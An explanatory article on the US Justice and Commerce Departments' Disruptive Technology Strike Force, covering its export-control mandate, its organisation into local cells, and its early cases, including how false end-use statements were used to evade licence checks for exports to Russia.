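# The Disruptive Technology Strike Force of the US Justice and Commerce Departments

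## Why the strike force was created and how it was organised

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force was a joint enforcement effort by the US Departments of Justice and Commerce to stop China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from illegally acquiring sensitive American technology. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, the Justice Department's second-ranking official, announced it in London on 16 February 2023. Two officials led the strike force from Washington, but local teams of prosecutors and federal agents, which the departments called cells, did most of the work. The cells enforced existing laws, mainly US export controls.

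### How US export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The controls at issue here apply mainly to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations. BIS handles civil violations, while the Justice Department has authority to prosecute criminal ones, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard in *DOJ and Commerce Announce New Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023).

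Before shipping, an exporter has to work out whether a licence is needed, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient means to do with it. Most shipments don't need one. Matthew Axelrod, who joined BIS as head of enforcement in December 2021, told trade lawyers in a 2024 speech, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, that American firms made more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021 and that BIS receives roughly 40,000 licence applications a year. One licence can cover many shipments, so these figures don't give the exact share of exports that are licensed. Still, the great majority of this trade leaves the country on the exporter's own judgement, and enforcement largely means finding the exporters who judged wrongly or lied.

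Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on who receives it. Commerce's public Entity List names foreign parties that may receive controlled US items only under a licence. Axelrod's May 2023 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), called the list "a licensing tool, not an enforcement one". In practice the difference is small, since most nominations came from analysts on his own staff and often grew out of investigations. But BIS's enforcement staff can only propose names, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also take part in the decision.

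BIS has substantial powers of its own, which *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024), given to a Senate subcommittee by Axelrod's deputy, lists. Its agents can inspect dual-use goods anywhere in the United States, detain shipments, issue administrative subpoenas, arrest suspects and visit recipients overseas to check that goods are where they should be. BIS can also fine a company or take away its right to export without bringing a criminal case. Its largest stand-alone penalty was $300 million, imposed in April 2023 on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. If a further violation looks imminent, BIS can act even faster by issuing a Temporary Denial Order, which bars a named party from taking part in exports of controlled US items. BIS can renew the order, which doesn't require a conviction.

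Unlike these measures, a criminal prosecution can send people to prison. ECRA reserves its criminal penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, for wilful violations. Broadly, this means prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. BIS can usually impose a civil penalty without proving this, so a company may be fined for an honest mistake about a licence even though the mistake is not a crime.

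A month before the strike force began, Jonathan Soong, who worked for a NASA contractor, pleaded guilty over a scheme to pass aeronautics software to Beihang University in Beijing. He admitted knowing that the university was on the Entity List, and was sentenced to 20 months in prison. When a defendant does not admit such knowledge, prosecutors try to prove it by pointing to concealment, such as false export forms, shell companies, or transshipment (sending goods through a third country to hide their destination). They can also bring charges under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which underlies most US economic sanctions, or for smuggling, money laundering or theft of trade secrets.

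### The pressures of 2022

The work of enforcing these laws grew sharply in 2022. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, the United States and its allies imposed sweeping sanctions and export restrictions on Russia. On 2 March the Justice Department set up Task Force KleptoCapture, a separate interagency effort to enforce them. BIS took part, and the task force gave its cases on Russian export evasion priority for criminal prosecution. KleptoCapture covered only Russia, so its remit did not include the new controls that BIS imposed on 7 October on China's purchases of advanced chips and the tools for making them.

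According to Axelrod, BIS had only about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts in late 2024 to cover every kind of controlled export across the whole country. Axelrod said the strike force was created around a short list of technologies because each investigation BIS opened meant not opening others. By this account, the strike force served as much to ration investigators as to pool powers.

The choice of target countries followed the intelligence agencies' ranking of threats. A second *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), given to a House subcommittee in December 2023, compared the agencies' first published annual threat assessment, from 2006, with the 2023 edition. The 2006 assessment put terrorism first and did not reach Russia until page 16 or China until page 20, while the 2023 edition opened with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, in that order.

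### The launch, and a term without a definition

Monaco announced the strike force at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. Most of the speech, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Disruptive Technologies*, was about state-backed hacking, the mass collection of personal data, and foreign investment as a route to American know-how. She turned to the strike force near the end, directly after promising that prosecutors would vigorously enforce the new chip controls. Monaco said the strike force would use intelligence and data analysis to target illicit actors, work with companies to protect supply chains, and give early warning of threats to assets such as semiconductors.

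The same day, the Justice Department named the four adversary states in *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* and listed the technologies their militaries and security services were seeking: artificial intelligence, supercomputing, quantum computing, the biosciences, and equipment and materials for advanced manufacturing. The department worried that an adversary could use these technologies to improve weapons design calculations, speed up military decisions, or break the encryption that protects classified communications. It also mentioned mass surveillance.

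No statute defined "disruptive technology". At Chatham House, Monaco defined it as "innovations fueling the next generation of military and national security capabilities", which could cover almost any new technology. Hughes Hubbard pointed out that US export-control law had not formally used the term before, and that it was distinct from "emerging and foundational technologies", which ECRA requires Commerce to identify. The list of technologies also changed, and by April 2024 Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department's co-lead, was including semiconductors and hypersonics (very fast missiles and aircraft), according to *Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*.

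The lack of a definition left prosecutors to choose which investigations deserved a cell's time and which finished cases the departments would count as the strike force's own. They still had to charge an existing offence and prove every element of it. A case about stolen source code could qualify as readily as one about missile parts. The law firm Steptoe noted that some of the first cases, announced in May 2023, concerned technology that people would ordinarily regard as commercial, such as parts for civilian aircraft. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, advised clients to expect more scrutiny of any technology that officials could "broadly" connect with national security.

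Paddy McGuinness, a former British deputy national security adviser and the other speaker at Chatham House, welcomed the initiative but warned that a campaign against specific technologies could turn into a general campaign against hostile states, at real economic cost. Monaco agreed that investment controls, at least, should be limited to particular sectors. According to the Chatham House transcript, an audience member also asked whether the strike force would deal with threats from allied countries. Monaco answered that adversaries were the priority because there was neither trust nor transparency about what they did with the technology. Her answer described policy, and the export laws also apply to shipments to friendly countries.

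### Leaders, agencies and cells

Each department supplied one leader. Olsen was the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), which oversees export-control prosecutions. Axelrod was the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, also joined the strike force.

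Below them came 14 U.S. Attorneys' Offices. The country has 94 of these, each the federal prosecutor's office for one judicial district. The 14 lay in 12 metropolitan regions:

- in the east, Boston, New York, Washington, Atlanta and Miami;
- in the middle of the country, Chicago, Dallas and Houston;
- in the west, Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Jose and Portland, Oregon.

The 12 regions include 14 offices because New York and Washington have two each. New York's are the Southern and Eastern Districts, and the Washington region's are the District of Columbia and the Eastern District of Virginia.

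Each cell consisted of agents from BIS, the FBI and HSI and an Assistant U.S. Attorney, the rank-and-file federal prosecutor who would take the case to court. By May 2023 there were 14 cells. An interagency group in Washington supported them. In *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*, Olsen described the group's job as finding gaps in enforcement and setting priorities.

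A BIS agent can subpoena an exporter's records and detain a shipment, but needs a prosecutor to bring charges, and prosecutors in a busy district have plenty of other work. A cell gave the agent a named prosecutor from the start. Kurland listed priority for criminal prosecution, "when appropriate", among the benefits to BIS, along with shared analysts and investigators. The prosecutor gained access to Temporary Denial Orders and Entity List nominations, which can hurt a foreign supplier who is unlikely ever to appear in an American court.

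### From a tip to a charge

Cases could start in several ways. Companies often reported their own potential violations, and BIS encouraged this. In April 2023 Axelrod announced that BIS would hold it against a company if it found a significant potential violation and chose not to disclose it. A company that reported someone else's violation could earn credit in any future enforcement case against it. Axelrod later reported that significant self-disclosures were nearly 70% higher in the 18 months after the policy than in the 18 months before.

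Banks were another source, through the suspicious activity reports they must file with the Treasury. From June 2022, BIS and the Treasury asked banks to include a set phrase in any report that might involve evasion of export controls on Russia, so that analysts could find it. In November 2023 they added a second phrase for evasion worldwide. Axelrod told the House subcommittee that by December 2023 BIS had reviewed over 500 marked reports and used nearly a fifth of them to give agents new leads, advance existing cases or support Entity List nominations. A year later the total was over 1,400, but BIS had used a smaller share, a little more than 160 reports, or about 11%.

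Analysts then tried to connect the lead to other information. The cells could draw on public records, commercial data and classified intelligence. Monaco had promised "real-time intelligence and 21st century data analytics" at the launch, but until October 2024 BIS staff compared the foreign parties in licence applications with intelligence holdings by hand, and checked only about 800 of some 40,000 applications a year. An automated system that BIS built with the National Security Agency then made it possible to screen them all.

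If the lead held up, the cell's agents investigated and its prosecutor judged whether the evidence could prove wilfulness in court. When the evidence was strong enough, the U.S. Attorney's Office brought charges in partnership with NSD. When it was not, or when the company had come forward itself, BIS could settle the matter with a civil penalty. For example, BIS fined TE Connectivity, a maker of electronic components, $5.8 million after the company disclosed that it had exported low-level items without authorisation to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programmes. *Export Enforcement* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's review of the year, credits that penalty to the strike force. A separate Export Enforcement Coordination Center at the Department of Homeland Security worked to prevent more than 20 federal agencies from interfering with one another's cases.

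The departments could also pursue criminal and administrative action at the same time. On 31 October 2023 federal agents arrested three people whom prosecutors accused of using two Brooklyn companies to buy millions of dollars' worth of dual-use electronics for customers in Russia. Some of the parts had the same make, model and part number as components in Russian weapons seized in Ukraine. A week later BIS issued a Temporary Denial Order against seven people and three companies it believed to belong to the network. The order could take effect immediately, without waiting for the criminal case to go through the courts. One of the three people arrested, Kristina Puzyreva, pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in February 2024.

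Kurland attributed that case to both KleptoCapture and the strike force, and such overlap was not unusual. Of the 14 cases that the Justice Department counted in *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024), seven concerned Russia, and the strike force worked on those with KleptoCapture. It is therefore hard to say what the strike force added to KleptoCapture's existing work in half of the first-year cases.

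### No statute or budget line of its own

The strike force appears to have had no statute, appropriation or staff of its own. The departments launched it by announcement and described it as a partnership. Monaco, answering a question at Chatham House, spoke of "pooling our experts", and the agents and prosecutors in the cells were existing agency employees.

A year after the launch, neither BIS nor NSD was asking Congress for a strike force programme. BIS requested $223.4 million and 611 positions for fiscal year 2025, but the increases listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) do not include one for the strike force. The largest new item for enforcement was $8 million and six positions for officers stationed abroad. NSD requested $143.5 million, and the only programme increase in the Department of Justice's *FY 2025 Performance Budget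 Congressional Submission* (2024) was $5 million to counter cyber threats. Either agency could still have moved money and people internally, which a list of increases would not show.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But GAO said BIS used the large increases of 2022 and 2023 mainly for the Russia controls and a new office for securing the communications supply chain. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. The shortage of investigators outlasted the Biden administration. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS asked for 290 more enforcement agents for fiscal year 2027, nearly twice as many as it had in total when Axelrod gave his count.

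The leaders could steer their existing staff without extra money. From October 2023, BIS judged its enforcement managers partly on how closely their investigations and leads matched the agency's priorities, including the strike force's technologies. That gave field offices a reason to favour a quantum-computing case over a routine one.

### Expansion and foreign partners

The strike force marked its first anniversary with a summit in Phoenix on 7 and 8 February 2024, at Arizona State University's law school. More than 200 people came. The first day was for law enforcement only, with case studies and a report from each cell. Companies and academics joined on the second day for sessions on compliance. Olsen and Axelrod announced there that teams would be added in three more districts: Eastern North Carolina (which includes Raleigh), Western Texas (Austin) and Southern Georgia (the port of Savannah).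 They also admitted a fifth agency, the Pentagon's Defense Criminal Investigative Service, to help protect defence-industry technology.

The two departments gave different totals for the expanded strike force. The Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* refers to reports from "all 15 of the local cells", but BIS described growth from 14 locations to 17. The most likely explanation is that some of the new teams had not started work by February. Officials used the figure of 17 from April 2024.

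Ukraine sent a delegation to Phoenix that included the head of the war crimes department in its prosecutor general's office and the deputy director of a forensic institute in Kyiv. Olsen and Axelrod had toured the institute during a visit that began on 30 October 2023. The institute stores drones, electronic components and other Russian equipment from the battlefield. Export investigators can use a part number on a recovered circuit board to trace the part to its manufacturer, then to a distributor, and eventually to the buyer who lied about where it was going.

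Cooperation with Japan and South Korea was more formal. At Camp David in August 2023, President Biden and the leaders of the two countries agreed to connect the strike force with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts. The three governments launched the resulting Disruptive Technology Protection Network in Washington on 25 April 2024 by signing two memoranda of intent. According to the Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Protection Network Summit*, the delegations included Japan's trade ministry, national police and customs bureau, and South Korea's trade, justice and foreign ministries and customs service.

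The memoranda provided for sharing information and good practice. Testifying two weeks before the signing, Kurland had described a more ambitious goal of extending the strike force's way of working to both countries, with interagency structures in each and joint approaches to investigations. In December 2024 Axelrod reported that the three countries' teams had met regularly to exchange information, most recently the week before.

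## The first five cases, announced in May 2023

On 16 May 2023, three months after the launch, the Justice Department announced four arrests and criminal charges in five cases, each from a different U.S. Attorney's Office. All four people arrested later pleaded guilty. The other two defendants were in China.

| Defendant | Office | Technology | Charges announced | Investigators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
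| Nikolaos Bogonikolos | Eastern New York | Electronics and test equipment for Russia | Wire fraud conspiracy, smuggling | FBI | Guilty plea, 15 months in prison |
| Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin | Arizona | Aircraft brakes for Russian airlines | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, money-laundering conspiracy | BIS and FBI | Guilty pleas, 70 months and two years in prison |
| Liming Li | Central California | Measurement software | Theft of trade secrets | FBI, helped by BIS | Guilty plea to one count of possession; sentencing set for May 2025 |
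| Weibao Wang | Northern California | Apple's self-driving technology | Theft and attempted theft of trade secrets | FBI | Fled to China in 2018; not in custody in May 2023 |
| Xiangjiang Qiao | Southern New York | Graphite for Iranian missiles | Sanctions evasion, bank fraud, money laundering | FBI | At large in China in May 2023 |

The guilty pleas confirmed only part of what prosecutors had first alleged, and in Li's case the difference was large.

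### How a false end-use statement gets past a licence check

Bogonikolos, a Greek businessman, ran the Aratos Group, a set of defence and technology companies in Greece and the Netherlands. One was a finalist in a NATO innovation competition in 2021. Prosecutors accused him of buying American equipment since 2017 for the Serniya network, a group of Moscow companies and foreign front companies that worked for Russia's intelligence services. The evidence against him came largely from emails that investigators obtained with search warrants. In *Affidavit and Complaint in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, the FBI agent Nicholas Milan (2023) described dozens of messages, contracts and invoices.

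Many of the orders depended on end-use statements, in which a buyer tells the seller who will use the goods, where, and for what. The exporter bases its decision about a licence on these answers, which it usually cannot check independently.

One order in the affidavit shows how the deception worked. In February 2021 a member of the network emailed a colleague a shopping list for a Russian metrology institute. The list included a frequency synthesiser made by a company in Colorado. The device needed a licence for export to Russia. On 23 April Aratos billed one of the network's British front companies €156,000 for the Colorado company's equipment. On 24 May, a month after invoicing the front company for the device, Aratos sent the manufacturer a statement signed by Bogonikolos. In it, Aratos named itself in the Netherlands as the end user, gave the purpose as "laboratory testing", and promised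 that the device would not be re-exported.

A manufacturer that believes such a statement can classify its product correctly but still apply the rules for the wrong country. The rules for the Netherlands, a NATO ally, are much looser than those for Russia. The exporter then names the Dutch buyer in the government's electronic export records, which BIS can see, so an honest American company puts the false answer on the official record. BIS never receives a licence application that mentions Russia, so it has nothing to refuse. Milan found no licence to export to Russia for any of the transactions in the affidavit.

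Checking names against the Entity List would not have helped either, because BIS added the main Serniya companies in March 2022 and the metrology institute that October, long after this order. An inspection in the Netherlands might have exposed the lie, but only at the right moment. Aratos forwarded another order, of 20 analogue-to-digital converters, to a shipping company in Hamburg that the network often used to move goods into Russia. The request for the converters had come from an email address linked to a unit of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

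Suppliers had some warning signs. A Florida company advertised its antennas as suitable for armoured vehicles and "tactical battlefield conditions", but Aratos said it wanted them for leisure and tourist boats. The company sold Aratos two in 2018 and eight more in 2020. In February 2018 a member of the network complained to Bogonikolos that other American and European companies were refusing to sell certain equipment to Russia. According to Milan, Bogonikolos offered to approach one of them differently and suggested adding an item or two so the company would not recognise the earlier request.

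Messages like these matter because prosecutors have to prove wilfulness. Bogonikolos would have found it hard to argue that he had misunderstood the rules. He had also written in a 2019 text message, "I sign that the items are only for Netherlands", followed by a winking face. Aratos kept spreadsheets of the network's orders, and one from October 2022 had a column for export controls, marked "YES" in red or "NO" in green.

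Bogonikolos was arrested in Paris on 9 May 2023. *Founder of European defense conglomerate pleads not guilty in US money laundering* (2024), from the legal news service MLex, reports that he pleaded not guilty at his first appearance in Brooklyn in April 2024 and remained in detention. The Justice Department's release on a co-defendant, *New Jersey Resident Sentenced for Role in Global Export Control and Sanctions Evasion Scheme* (2025), reports that Bogonikolos later pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and conspiracy to violate ECRA and received 15 months in prison. The co-defendant, Vadim Yermolenko, received 30 months. If Bogonikolos was in custody continuously from his arrest, he had been held for more than 11 months by his first appearance in Brooklyn, and such time normally counts towards a federal sentence. He admitted joining the two conspiracies, but his plea doesn't confirm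 every order in the affidavit.

### Aircraft brakes for Russian airlines

The Arizona case produced the longest prison term of the five. Around May 2022, soon after new export controls had cut Russian airlines off from American suppliers, Patsulya and Besedin began taking orders for aircraft parts from Russian buyers, mostly commercial airlines. The two men, Russian nationals living in Florida, bought the parts in the United States through Patsulya's Florida company, MIC P&I, and lied about where the parts were going.

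The best-documented deal concerned carbon disc brakes for the Boeing 737. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that in August 2022 Besedin found an Arizona supplier offering seven sets at $70,000 each. Patsulya offered them to the Russian airline Smartavia at $103,000 each. On 8 September both men travelled to Arizona to close a deal. They told the supplier, in person and on signed compliance forms, that the parts were going to Turkey. The money came from a Russian airline through a Turkish bank account.

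They used the same basic lie as Bogonikolos, but here, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Export Control Evasion Scheme Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison* (2025), the government detained several shipments of brake parts before they left the country. At least $4.58 million from Russian airlines reached accounts linked to MIC P&I to pay for parts. Because that money was for planned exports, it doesn't show how much equipment arrived in Russia.

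Both men pleaded guilty and admitted knowing that the parts needed a licence. In December 2024, a judge sentenced Besedin to two years in prison. Patsulya, whom the court found to be an organiser and leader, received 70 months in April 2025. He also had to forfeit assets worth $4.58 million, including a luxury car and a boat.

At the original announcement, Olsen described both Russian cases as involving procurement networks "created to help the Russian military and intelligence services". That description fits the Serniya allegations much better than the Arizona case, in which the known customers were mainly civilian airlines.

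### Liming Li and the measurement software

Li, a mathematician and software engineer, worked from 1996 to 2018 for a Japanese-owned maker of measuring instruments and its research subsidiary in southern California. He then worked for a second company until November 2019. Both companies developed software for measuring manufactured parts very precisely. Prosecutors said this kind of software could be used to make parts for nuclear submarines and military aircraft, and that exporting it to China required a licence.

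According to the FBI agent Katherine Miller (2023), in *Criminal Complaint*, the second company's security staff found Li trying to download files to a personal hard drive after it dismissed him. On his work laptop they found a folder called "ChinaGovernment", with documents about his attempts to join the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese state scheme for recruiting experts abroad, and to offer technology to Chinese businesses and government bodies. In March 2020, Miller wrote, Li signed an agreement with a manufacturer in Suzhou, and when agents searched his home that September, they found millions of files belonging to the two companies. She wrote that Li first denied having their source code, then admitted having it and said he had consulted it while writing software for his own business.

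The Justice Department's announcement gives two dates for Li's arrest, 5 May in the summary and 6 May in the description of the case. The court record supports 6 May. In the complaint, filed on 5 May, Miller noted that Li was due to fly back to the United States the next day. *Sentencing Memorandum*, by Li's lawyers Daniel Olmos and Huan-Ting Wu (2025), also dates the arrest to 6 May.

Although Miller's affidavit sought evidence of export-control offences and economic espionage, the complaint charged only theft of trade secrets. An export charge would have required proof that Li had sent or taken controlled software abroad, or shared it with a foreign national. The indictment on 19 May was narrower still, charging six counts of possessing trade secrets without authorisation.

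Li pleaded guilty to one of those counts on 27 February 2025. According to the summary of his plea agreement in the Justice Department's *Inland Empire Man Pleads Guilty to Possessing Trade Secrets* (2025), he admitted downloading his first employer's proprietary information without permission and keeping it after he lost his job. He opened it more than once while working for the Suzhou company, which made chains and bearings. He also admitted that he used it for his own economic benefit and that this would harm the first employer's interests.

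Those admissions do not include giving the files to anyone. But in the same release, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office included Li among people who "willingly hand it over, as Mr. Li has done and now acknowledged". Olmos and Wu wrote that years of investigation had found no evidence that Li passed his first employer's information to any third party, including the Suzhou company. They were arguing for a light sentence, so they had good reason to put this strongly. Still, the offence Li admitted was possession, and the $206,582 loss that both sides accepted also gives little sign of a transfer. Of that, $188,907 was Li's income from the Suzhou company and $17,675 was what his former employer had spent on its own investigation.

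The recommended range under federal sentencing guidelines was 8 to 14 months in prison. Li's lawyers asked for the 16 days he had already served, and the judge set sentencing for 8 May 2025. It is unclear what sentence he received.

### Two defendants in China

Wang joined Apple in March 2016 and worked on autonomous systems, the hardware and software that can be used for self-driving cars. According to the indictment, he accepted a job in November 2017 with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars, but waited more than four months to tell Apple he was leaving. After his last day, 16 April 2018, Apple found from its network logs that he had opened large amounts of confidential material shortly before he left.

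Agents searched Wang's home in Mountain View on 27 June 2018 and found large quantities of Apple's data. Wang, who was there, told them he had no plans to travel. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's (2023) summary of the indictment, he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou at 8.34 that evening and boarded the flight before midnight. Almost five years later a grand jury charged him with six counts, one for each category of trade secret. By then prosecutors believed he was working for a Chinese competitor in autonomous vehicles.

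The case against Qiao has a weaker connection to American technology. He worked for Sinotech Dalian, a Chinese company that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2014 for helping Iran obtain materials for ballistic missiles. Prosecutors alleged that between March 2019 and September 2022 he tried to supply Iran with isostatic graphite, a very fine-grained material used in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of long-range missiles. He allegedly opened a bank account in a front company's name to hide Sinotech Dalian's role in the deal, and the account received two transfers totalling just over $15,000 from an American bank.

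The dollar payments, which the sanctions prohibited, gave prosecutors their link to the United States. The Justice Department did not describe the graphite itself as American. Prosecutors brought nine counts under IEEPA and the laws on bank fraud and money laundering. The department referred to a "purported Iranian entity", which leaves open whether a real Iranian customer existed, and it did not allege that any graphite had reached Iran.

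The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so neither man is likely to stand trial unless he travels. Publishing the charges still makes travel riskier for them and warns companies that might deal with them.

### Mixed charges and older investigations

The strike force was built around export controls, but its first cases involved varied charges. Only the Arizona complaint directly charged a violation of ECRA, although the smuggling charge against Bogonikolos also rested on export rules. Paul, Weiss pointed out that the cases against Li and Wang did not allege export violations, even though Monaco had said at the launch that the work would focus on such violations. The firm concluded that the government saw many ways of obtaining American technology as a serious threat.

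The investigations also varied in how much the strike force's agencies worked together. The FBI worked on all five cases. According to the announcement, BIS jointly led only the Arizona investigation and assisted in Li's. Homeland Security Investigations is listed only as a supporting agency in Arizona.

At least three of the investigations were under way before the strike force existed. Agents had searched Wang's home in 2018 and Li's in 2020, and the prosecutors' file number on the Bogonikolos complaint dates from 2019. A grand jury had indicted several members of the Serniya network in December 2022. The strike force may still have helped to finish these investigations.

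The timing of the charges somewhat supports Olsen's claim that the five cases showed an ability to "accelerate investigations". Four of the five sets of charges date from 11 April to 11 May 2023, within five weeks of the announcement. But prosecutors could also have timed charges that were nearly ready so that the new strike force had something to announce.

Many cases under the China Initiative, an earlier Justice Department programme that Olsen had ended, involved academic researchers. Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics observed in *New DOJ Technology Protection Team Makes First Charges* (2023) that none of the new cases did. None concerned AI chips either, the high-end processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Wang's case, which involved technology for self-driving cars, came closest to AI.

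## How much of its later work concerned advanced chips and artificial intelligence

In February 2024 Monaco gave another speech in Britain, on the national security risks of artificial intelligence. According to the Department of Justice's *FACT SHEET* (2024) on the strike force's first year, she explained why AI was "a top enforcement priority" for the strike force. The cases only weakly support that description. Official releases and one law firm's summary tie 21 cases to the strike force between its launch and January 2025. Two concerned AI: Wang's, about self-driving cars, and the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole files about the company's AI supercomputers. None was about smuggling AI chips.

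### The official counts

The fact sheet counts 14 cases in the first year, of which seven concerned Russia, four China, three Iran and none North Korea. The trade newsletter WTTL (2024) reproduced a different text of the same fact sheet that gives eight, three and three. The counts differ because of one Belgian defendant, Hans De Geetere. The newsletter's text lists him under Russia and refers to circuits and surveillance technology for both Russia and China. The version on the department's website mentions only accelerometers, a type of motion sensor, for buyers in China.

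The fact sheet also dates the charges against Baoxia Liu and three other Chinese nationals to January 2023, a month before the strike force was formed. Prosecutors accused the four of smuggling parts for drones and ballistic missiles to Iran through Chinese front companies. The correct year is probably 2024, since the Bureau of Industry and Security lists charges matching this description among its 2024 results.

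By 16 September 2024 the strike force's total had reached 24 cases and 34 defendants, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Axelrod put the number of cases at 25 that December, as reported in WorldECR's *Export control enforcement ‘transformed’ since Ukraine invasion, BIS says* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the last count before the change of administration, 26, in its *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review* (2025), published on 2 January, and said that 15 of these cases dated from 2024. These totals count cases charged, so they include defendants who have never appeared in court.

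Official releases identify 19 of the cases. Perkins Coie's *Strike Force Cases Highlight Focus on National Security Priorities* (2024) adds two more, because the law firm counted five cases in the September announcement, while the Justice Department's release described three.

| Technology | Russia | China | Iran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic components and test equipment | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
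| Aircraft parts and ground equipment | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Manufacturing machines, software and materials | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Missile-sensor designs and aerospace software | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI and self-driving technology | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **5** | **21** |

The groups are rough, and someone else might move a case or two between them, but that would not change the AI count much. Even if all five remaining cases concerned AI, the total would be seven out of 26.

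### Ordinary electronics and AI chips

Officials often described the goods in the Russian cases as semiconductors. AI chips are semiconductors too, but they have little in common with those goods as targets for export enforcement.

A drone or guided missile needs chips to process signals from its sensors, control its motors and communicate by radio. Many of these chips are cheap, have been on the market for years, and are sold in large quantities by distributors, including for use in cars and factory equipment. Washington restricts them mainly because of their destination. Ilya Kahn, a businessman with operations in Brooklyn and Los Angeles, allegedly exported hundreds of thousands of semiconductors to a single sanctioned Russian company. The restrictions also cover very simple parts. In 2024 BIS fined a California company $3.3 million for sending Russia transistors and related products,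 some of them on a list of goods Russia's weapons makers particularly need.

An AI chip is valuable because of how much it can calculate. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a large model, and the chips have to exchange data very quickly. The October 2022 controls on China therefore applied to chips based on their performance. A guided missile can fly without an AI chip, and the parts in the Russian cases would be of little use for training a large model.

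Investigators' work also differs. Ordinary components come from many manufacturers through many distributors, and a single order may be worth too little to attract attention. AI chips come from a few designers and usually travel inside expensive servers. A false statement about the destination can defeat the controls in either trade, but experience with one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

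### How one network supplied drone parts

Homeland Security agents arrested Denis Postovoy, a Russian citizen living in the United States, in Sarasota, Florida, on 16 September 2024. The indictment describes a supply chain, running from at least February 2022, for microelectronics that can be used in drones.

Postovoy and his associates placed the orders with American distributors through companies that he owned or operated, including three in Hong Kong: WowCube HK, JST Group Hong Kong and Jove HK. As with Aratos, the distributors would have seen a customer outside Russia. Postovoy also had a company in Russia, Vector Group.

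According to prosecutors, Postovoy repeatedly gave false end users and destinations on export documents. The goods then went to Russia through Hong Kong, Switzerland or other intermediate stops. Payments went from accounts in Hong Kong, Russia and elsewhere to the suppliers' American banks. Because of those transfers, prosecutors charged Postovoy with money laundering as well as conspiracy to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the United States.

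Bogonikolos had lent his buyers the name of an established European defence group. Postovoy allegedly relied on trading companies he controlled, which are easy to replace. The network that used two Brooklyn companies had another advantage, because a distributor selling to a customer in New York may think the sale is domestic and needs no export licence. Perkins Coie therefore advised technology companies to vet even their American customers and find out who those customers were buying for.

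It is unclear how Postovoy's case ended, but other Russian cases produced convictions. By the end of 2024 all three defendants in the Brooklyn case, Nikolay Goltsev, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov and Kristina Puzyreva, had pleaded guilty. Maxim Marchenko, a Russian who used shell companies in Hong Kong to obtain military-grade electronics, received three years in prison in July 2024. Cyprus extradited Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German national whom prosecutors accused of buying microelectronics for suppliers to Russia's arms industry.

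The chips in these cases were ordinary, but they had a clear military purpose. Still, the strike force's work had moved far from the technologies named at its launch. The second Russian case announced in September 2024 concerned laser welding machines, which Samer Bhambhani of Massachusetts and a Russian, Maksim Teslenko, allegedly exported between about 2015 and 2021 to a plant belonging to Russia's state nuclear corporation. Prosecutors said Teslenko knew that the machines were for nuclear weapons work.

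The Iranian cases had even less to do with AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Arrest* (2024) covers Abolfazi Bazzazi and his son, whom prosecutors accused of seeking aircraft ground equipment, flame detectors and firefighting equipment. Both remained at large. Perkins Coie describes two more cases, both involving dual US-Iranian citizens. Goodarzi allegedly carried aircraft parts to Iran in his luggage, and Nader allegedly sought components for Iranian military aircraft, including the F-4, a fighter that first flew in 1958.

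### Stolen designs and software

Apart from De Geetere's, the Chinese cases mostly concerned information. Chenguang Gong, a chip designer whom agents arrested in February 2024, designed readout circuits, which process the signal from an infrared sensor and have nothing to do with AI. These sensors allow satellites to detect missile launches and military aircraft to spot incoming heat-seeking missiles.

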